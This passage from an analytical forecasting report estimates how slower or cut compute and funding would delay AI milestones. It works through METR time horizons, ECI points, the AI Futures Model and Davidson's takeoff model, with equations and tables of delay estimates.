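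The published dates imply that time horizon grows at a little over a third of its old pace. A working month is about four working weeks, so going from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon takes two doublings, or 14 months on the old trend. In the forecast, it takes about two years longer, or 38 months in all. Each further year's worth of progress on the old trend therefore adds about 1.7 years of delay. These figures are approximate because they come from delays rounded to whole years.

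Requiring higher reliability lengthens the forecast delay for the same reason. A model's time horizon at 80 per cent success is shorter than its horizon at 50 per cent, so it takes longer to reach one month, and more of that time falls in the period of slower compute growth.

### How firm the delays are

The delays would be much longer if each doubling of time horizon took a larger multiple of effective compute than the last. In the main forecast, this multiple is constant. Whitfill and colleagues ran a second forecast in which it grows, because time horizon levelled off slightly among the largest models they tested. In that forecast, the delay for a one-week horizon is seven years instead of two.

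Whitfill and colleagues consider their main delay estimates a lower bound if returns flatten at all. But the evidence for flattening comes from only two model families, and the seven-year delay assumes that the flattening continues at much larger scales. The two-year and seven-year estimates differ so much mainly because such forecasts are sensitive to a slight bend in the curve.

Laboratories could also postpone the slowdown by moving compute from experiments to training, a shift the main forecast rules out. If a laboratory's research compute stopped growing and it raised the share going to final training runs from 10 to 20 per cent over a year, training compute would double and experiment compute would fall by 11 per cent. With the values above for ε and λ ÷ β, the equation for time horizon gives growth of about 30 per cent over that year, whereas the simple proportional rule gives none.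 The laboratory could double the training share only about three times.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's data because no other company had as long a record of both compute and time horizons. If OpenAI alone ran short of money, a rival such as Anthropic could keep advancing the frontier, and the delay would be shorter. If the whole industry ran short, OpenAI's experience would be a better guide, though companies with other sources of income might still slow down less.

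### Larger budgets since 2025

OpenAI's spending plans have grown since the forecast. The Information's 2025 article put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion, while the company's July 2026 projection was $856 billion, about 2.4 times as much. The two totals may not cover the same years.

If research compute in 2030 were also 2.4 times as high, time horizon would be about 2.4 times as long under the proportional rule. That increase would otherwise take about two years at the slower growth rate after 2028, so the one-month horizon at 50 per cent success would arrive in about 2031 instead of 2033. This is a rough calculation, not a new run of the model.

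The larger budget shortens the delay only if OpenAI can pay for it and suppliers can build the data centres. The sell-off since October makes that funding less certain. Longer lead times would also push part of the spending into later years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives them as a reason to expect slower growth. Readers can test cases between the two projections with Whitfill and colleagues' web tool, which converts any path of spending or FLOP into a path for time horizon.

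### Faster growth in time horizons

Time horizons have also grown faster than the seven-month trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a February 2026 post, reports that METR's update early that year put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, up from 3.3-fold. The post argues that AI may depend less on compute than researchers had thought, because companies achieved the faster growth without increasing their compute costs any faster than before.

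The new rate is hard to explain with the model of Whitfill and colleagues. If ε is still 0.454 and training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms must become about 32 times as efficient each year for time horizon to grow tenfold. With λ ÷ β at 0.95, that would require experimental compute to grow about 38-fold a year, but OpenAI's total compute grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Either ε has risen, or something other than experimental compute has sped up algorithmic progress.

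The most likely cause of the faster growth is reinforcement learning, which companies could expand cheaply from a low base. The February post forecasts that growth will return to its old pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. Even if it does, two years of faster growth would leave horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend.

The size of the acceleration differs on other measures. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the ECI frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards, while time horizon grew only 40 per cent faster from October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as fast, best fits three measures, but several other curves fit almost as well. It finds no acceleration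 on a fourth measure.

Recent time horizons are also very uncertain. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few difficult ones to set an upper limit. Part of the apparent acceleration could therefore be a statistical artefact.

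A higher starting point still shortens the forecast delay considerably. From 12 hours, a one-month horizon is about 3.8 doublings away. Models would reach it in spring 2028 at the old pace of seven months per doubling, or in spring 2027 at four months per doubling. Both dates come before the slowdown in the original forecast would have had much effect. The four-year delay at 50 per cent success would then almost disappear, unless spending slowed earlier than in OpenAI's 2025 plans. If the true horizon was only 5 hours, models would reach one month in early 2029 at the old pace, and the slowdown would still delay that by nearly two years.

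The same reasoning shortens the delay at 80 per cent success. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of about 4 hours in early 2026. At the old pace, that horizon would reach one month in mid-2029, about a year and a half after growth slows in the original forecast. The delay would then be a little over two years instead of seven.

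Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos's high scores might come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which companies may be unable to repeat. If so, time horizon still depends strongly on compute, and slower compute growth would have a larger effect than the February post implies.

### AI doing the research

The forecast assumes that automated research will not accelerate progress on fixed hardware, and Whitfill and colleagues say it holds only until such an acceleration begins. Kwa and colleagues expected compute limits to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but thought AI would do much of the research once horizons reached tens of hours. Automated research would then shorten the wait for a one-month horizon.

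Anthropic may have started to see this effect. METR spent August to October 2026 examining the company's internal data, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that figure very uncertain.

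Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as finding no sign that a shortage of training or experimental compute would stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this finding because its view of the limits had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

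Extra spending may explain more of the acceleration than METR's estimate suggests. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to account for much of the acceleration. He also notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with the frontier. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out a larger role for spending, because companies also spend on experiments, data and compute to run AI researchers.

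If automated researchers can replace experiments, a slowdown in spending would cause a shorter delay than forecast. But METR studied Anthropic while the company's compute was growing rapidly, and found that AI mostly assisted staff rather than working alone. METR's evidence is therefore a poor guide to how fast automated researchers could improve algorithms on a flat budget.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

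A model may reach a one-month horizon on METR's tasks long before it can reliably do a month of real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that its human testers know less about each task than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs. The testers' times therefore probably overstate how long an expert would need.

Naam compares the benchmark with records of AI use inside companies. He estimates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Companies may also give their models unusually difficult work.

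If that 33-fold gap stayed the same, models would need five more doublings to do on real work what they can do on the benchmark. Those doublings would take about three years at the old pace and eight years at the reduced pace in the forecast, adding five years to the delay. A compute slowdown could therefore delay the automation of long projects by years even if it only slightly delayed the next benchmark milestone.

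### A flat budget in ECI points

The ECI allows a separate estimate for a laboratory that rents its compute and spends the same amount every year. At Epoch AI's growth rates, its training compute would rise 1.49× a year instead of 5×, as chips got cheaper. The following figures are calculated from published rates and are not a published forecast.

If algorithmic progress continued as before, the laboratory would lose only the gains from additional compute:

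points a year = 14 − slope × (log₁₀ 5 − log₁₀ 1.49)

With a slope of 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, the frontier would rise by 9.2 points a year, and with a slope of 15, by 6.1. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the whole 14 points would shrink by the same ratio:

points a year = 14 × ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5 = 3.5

The table gives the delay for a gain of 28 points, which would take two years if the trend continued. The middle rows assume that half of algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, which is roughly the share Forethought's calculation suggests.

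| Algorithmic progress | ECI points per tenfold increase in compute | ECI points a year | Time to gain 28 points | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 9.2 | 9.2 | 3.1 years | 1.1 years |
| Continues as before | 15 | 6.1 | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Half depends on compute growth | 9.2 | 6.3 | 4.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Half depends on compute growth | 15 | 4.8 | 5.8 years | 3.8 years |
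| Depends wholly on compute growth | any | 3.5 | 8.1 years | 6.1 years |

At the slower rates, time horizon would also take longer to double. By the rule of thumb that each doubling takes five ECI points, time horizon doubles every 4.3 months on the trend, every 6.5 months in the first row of the table and every 17 months in the last.

The *Rosetta Stone* split between compute and algorithms gives nearly the same result as the first row, with about 7 ECI points a year from better algorithms and 1.6 from cheaper chips. But Ho and colleagues' range for algorithms alone is equivalent to 2 to 12 points a year, so the data also fit much longer or shorter delays.

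The 6.1-year delay in the last row is probably too long even if algorithms depend entirely on compute, because algorithmic progress would take time to slow down. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this adjustment period because it lasts only months when compute grows quickly, but it would last much longer on a flat budget. With λ and β both at 1, half of the adjustment takes about six months if experimental compute grows fourfold a year, but 21 months if it grows 1.49-fold.

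With this adjustment, the frontier would rise by about 6.5 points in the first year and 4.7 in the second, and the yearly gain would then gradually approach 3.5 points. The 28-point gain would take 6.4 years, a delay of 4.4 years instead of 6.1. This assumes that training and experimental compute had both been growing fivefold a year, with algorithms improving at the same rate.

For companies that own their chips, a flat budget would have a milder effect at first, because the world's stock of compute would still double in the first year. If training compute grew as fast as the stock and algorithms improved as before, the frontier would rise by 8 to 10 points that year, depending on the slope, instead of 6 to 9. The benefit would shrink each year as the stock's growth fell towards 1.49×.

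## Forecast delays if compute is cut outright

In 2026 simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a laboratory that permanently lost 90 per cent of its research compute made progress about six times more slowly than one whose compute had stopped growing. That figure is the median, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. The simulated laboratory cut compute for final training runs, experiments and its AI researchers by the same proportion. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, designed the original model to predict when AI systems will take over AI research.

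Investors alone are unlikely to cause such a deep cut, since a laboratory that halved its budget could have its old compute back within two years. A law might come closer. One proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require American companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, most of which they would have to publish. That would leave 5 per cent for improving capabilities, though the group assumes that the safety research would improve them about as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. For a company that gives half its compute to research, as OpenAI did in 2025, the resulting total of about 10 per cent would be a fivefold cut.

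### Why progress falls and then partly recovers

The modified model treats AI development as one continuous training run. Each year's training adds to a running total of effective compute, which determines how capable the best model is:

growth rate of Q = C × A ÷ Q

Q is the total effective compute so far, C is the training compute used each year, and A is algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose Q is 10²⁸ and the laboratory adds 10²⁸ a year. After a tenfold cut in C, it adds only 10²⁷, so Q grows by 10 per cent a year instead of 100. Capability does not fall, because the laboratory keeps its best model. If researchers then find a method that doubles efficiency, the laboratory can add 2 × 10²⁷ a year. The method helps only through new training, and the laboratory can do only a tenth as much of that as before.

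Progress therefore slows tenfold at first. It then recovers somewhat, because better algorithms make the remaining compute more effective while the total hardly grows. The recovery ends when Q grows as fast as A.

Other forecasting models, including the original AI Futures Model, multiply today's algorithmic efficiency by all the training compute used so far. This method misjudges the slowdown when compute drops suddenly. If a forecaster represents the cut by reducing past compute tenfold, the forecast exaggerates the slowdown, because the best AI model immediately loses nine tenths of its effective compute even though the company still has that model. If the forecaster leaves past compute unchanged, progress slows by only about half or less, which is too little, because every new algorithm is treated as improving all earlier training runs without using more compute.

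The modified model may underestimate the slowdown because it leaves out the time needed to train new models from scratch. A new architecture usually requires this, and it would take far longer after a tenfold cut in compute. Some other new methods can improve existing models cheaply. DeepSeek, for example, turned V3 into R1 for about a twentieth of the cost of V3's final run.

### Deriving the slowdown factor

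The model's equation for research is a version of the ideas-production equation:

growth rate of A = R ÷ A^b

R is research effort, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The cut reduces research effort by a factor of m and slows progress by a factor of N.

Imagine two laboratories at the same level of capability, one with constant training compute and the other with a tenth as much. Once progress has settled, Q and A grow at the same rate within each laboratory. Because both have the same Q, their growth rates are proportional to C × A, or training compute times algorithmic efficiency. The smaller laboratory has a tenth of the compute and grows at 1/N of the rate, so its algorithms must be 10 ÷ N times as efficient as the other's.

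Those better algorithms also make its next ideas harder to find, by a factor of (10 ÷ N)^b. It has m times less research effort as well, so:

N = m × (10 ÷ N)^b

Solving for N gives:

N = (m × 10^b)^(1 ÷ (1 + b))

If m is 4 and b is 1, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. The smaller laboratory reaches each level of capability with algorithms 1.6 times as efficient as the larger laboratory's. Its ideas are 1.6 times harder to find and it has a quarter of the research effort, so it progresses 6.3 times more slowly.

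When b is close to zero, ideas hardly get harder to find, so N is close to m. The laboratory can then make up for its lost training compute with better algorithms, and only the loss of research effort slows it down. When b is very large, algorithms barely improve, and N approaches the full factor of 10.

For a cut of a different size, the factor by which compute falls replaces the 10. If research effort falls fourfold in a tenfold cut, the same elasticity implies that it falls about 1.5-fold when compute halves. With b at 1, halving compute then slows progress by a factor of 1.7, and a fivefold cut slows it by a factor of 3.6.

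### How firm the inputs are

This table applies the formula to a tenfold cut:

| Fall in research effort (m) | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (m = 1) | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 4-fold | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The AI Futures team estimated from interviews and surveys of AI researchers that ten times the experimental compute would raise research effort 2.5-fold. If a tenfold cut reduces research effort by the same factor, m is 2.5 and progress slows fivefold. The elasticity of 0.56 from Anthropic's reconstructed budget gives a similar result, with m at 3.6 and N at 6.0.

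However, a cut in compute may slow progress more than an equal increase would speed it up. Suppose that researchers and compute are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and that ten times the compute still raises research effort 2.5-fold. A tenfold cut would then reduce research effort to a seventh, because researchers would have too few experiments to work with. With b at 1, progress would slow by a factor of 8.4.

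Most of the spread in the simulations comes from uncertainty about how fast algorithms are improving. When research advances at a steady rate, b equals the growth rate of research effort divided by that of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose research effort doubles every year. If efficiency also doubles, b is 1, but if efficiency rises tenfold, b is 0.3. With m at 4, the slowdown is 6.3-fold when b is 1 and 4.9-fold when b is 0.3.

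METR's investigation of Anthropic has not settled how fast algorithms are improving. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR would not be surprised if the company's overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

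The date of the cut matters less. With the team's median values, the slowdown ranges from 5.2-fold to about 6-fold, depending on how capable AI is when the cut comes. It is about fivefold if the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder milestone, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

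### From a slowdown factor to a date

The sixfold figure compares cutting compute with holding it constant, but most published forecasts assume compute will grow. Multiplying the wait in those forecasts by six would therefore give the wrong answer.

With one set of Kokotajlo's parameters, the original AI Futures Model predicts an Automated Coder in 2030. If training and experimental compute stop growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039, twelve years after the freeze instead of three. In this model, about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort comes from growth in experimental compute, and the rest comes from growth in staff. After the freeze, algorithmic progress averages about half its former pace over the twelve years, gradually slowing towards 30 per cent. Training runs also stop getting larger, so overall progress is about a quarter as fast.

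A tenfold cut at the start of 2027 would slow progress by roughly another factor of five, stretching the twelve years to sixty. That is too long to be a realistic forecast, because chips would keep getting cheaper. If performance per dollar kept rising 1.49× a year, a laboratory with a tenth of its old budget would regain all its compute in under six years. The simulations of a cut also hold labour constant, while the 2039 date allows it to grow.

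Delays are much shorter when the milestone is close. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029 instead, the same parameters give an Automated Coder in March 2031, about 2.2 years later, compared with 1.2 years if compute keeps growing. Research effort does not fall when growth stops, so losing the extra experiments takes time to slow progress. Later milestones are delayed more. The step from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, takes 1.3 years by default, but four years if compute stops growing in 2029 and more than five if it stops in 2027.

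### How forecasting models treat spending

Tom Davidson's takeoff model includes growth in spending directly. He developed it in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of intellectual tasks, weighted by economic value, to all of them. His best guess was that this advance would require 10,000 times as much effective compute.

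Davidson also estimated how many tenfold steps each source of growth provides in a year:

| Source of growth | Past decade | While AI goes from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper compute | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

At 1.3 steps a year, the transition takes 3.1 years. Without the growth in spending, it takes 4.0 years, or 6.7 if algorithmic progress also halves for lack of experiments. These calculations use Davidson's averages, not a new run of his model. The size of the gap matters at least as much as spending, because he considered a gap of one to eight tenfold steps plausible. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives a chance of about 15 per cent that the transition lasts less than a year, and about 60 per cent that it lasts less than five years.

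The model's dates are also sensitive to its inputs. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the model originally predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would arrive in 2040. Compute then grew and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with newer data the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

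Epoch AI's GATE model instead calculates the optimal level of investment, which it put at $25 trillion immediately. Epoch AI calls that result dubious. It is about 34 times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on all capital projects in 2026. GATE does not explicitly include construction times, and its optimum does not reflect investors' caution, so it is poorly suited to estimating the effects of a funding shortfall. GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median parameters.

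The AI Futures Model treats compute growth as an input. By default, growth in experimental compute slows from about 3× a year to 2× by 2030, and growth in human labour slows from 2× to 1.5×. The team expects limits on investment, chip production, energy and recruitment to slow growth at some point. In most of the model's simulations, most progress towards AGI comes from better software, but improving the software depends on experiments. In some simulations, AI self-improvement stalls, and superintelligence arrives only after compute has grown further.

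The group's newer, simpler method has no separate input for spending. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding, starting from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI currently doubles programmers' speed. It assumes that the speed-up, minus one, grows exponentially. This implicitly assumes that the compute growth behind the past trend will continue, so the method would give too early a date if funding fell.

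### Forecasters' dates and their conditions

In November 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50 per cent chance of this before 2029. The group changed their forecasts mainly because METR's estimates imply that AI is already speeding up progress more than they had expected. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

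Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz considers such a researcher somewhat less than 50 per cent likely in 2027, and also says the dates would move later if companies or governments paced or paused development.

A funding shortfall would do little to delay an event in 2027, because companies that run short of money now will mostly cancel data centres due in 2028 or later. An immediate cut in the use of existing chips could still delay it. If the November forecast is too early, a shortfall would have more time to take effect.

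Edelman and Ho expect slower growth in compute to slow AI progress, first because developers would run fewer or smaller experiments, and later because their training runs would be smaller than the trend implies. The effect would be weaker if developers built data centres much faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished Colossus in 122 days instead of the typical two years. Investors might also commit money sooner if they could better predict the economic returns.

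A cut in one country would affect the world's best models less than a global cut. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. That is longer than the four to eight months it estimates for the current American lead, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models and methods to learn from.

### The same milestone under two methods

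The AI Futures Model and the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues both use METR's time horizons, so they can be applied to the same milestone. The table assumes that an Automated Coder is three years away if compute keeps growing. The twelve-year figure comes directly from a model run, and the rest are rough calculations from the published equations and results.

| Method | Compute from now on | Wait |
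|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Stays constant | 12 years |
| AI Futures Model | Falls tenfold, then stays constant | about 60 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues, compute only | Grows 1.49× a year, as on a flat budget | up to 10 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues, with staff growth | Stays constant | up to 30 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues, compute only | Stays constant | about 3,000 years |

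The last figure assumes that experimental compute is the only input to research. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency have each been growing fourfold a year, three more years at those rates would multiply effective compute by 4,096. With compute constant, the whole gain has to come from better algorithms. If λ and β are both 1, efficiency rises each year by only 1.39 times its starting level, so a 4,096-fold gain takes about 3,000 years.

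Allowing staff numbers to grow removes most of this difference. When Whitfill and colleagues include labour in their model, halving compute growth slows progress by about 45 per cent. By the same equation, stopping compute growth slows progress by about 90 per cent, so three years' progress takes 30 years at the new pace. The actual wait would be shorter because algorithmic progress takes time to slow down. The AI Futures Model's figure of twelve years already includes this adjustment.

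The two methods therefore differ mainly in whether research effort can keep growing without more compute. In the AI Futures Model it can, through more staff, AI systems that write code, and AI systems that choose better experiments. But a lack of compute still strongly limits that growth. In the model, a hundred times as much coding labour raises research effort only two- or threefold, and no amount of coding labour alone can raise it more than 15-fold.

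METR found that AI already speeds up Anthropic's research. This supports including labour in the forecast, since AI systems can add labour faster than a company can hire people. But a tenfold cut in research compute would also cut the number of AI systems doing research tenfold, unless the laboratory took compute from experiments or made the systems need less compute to run.
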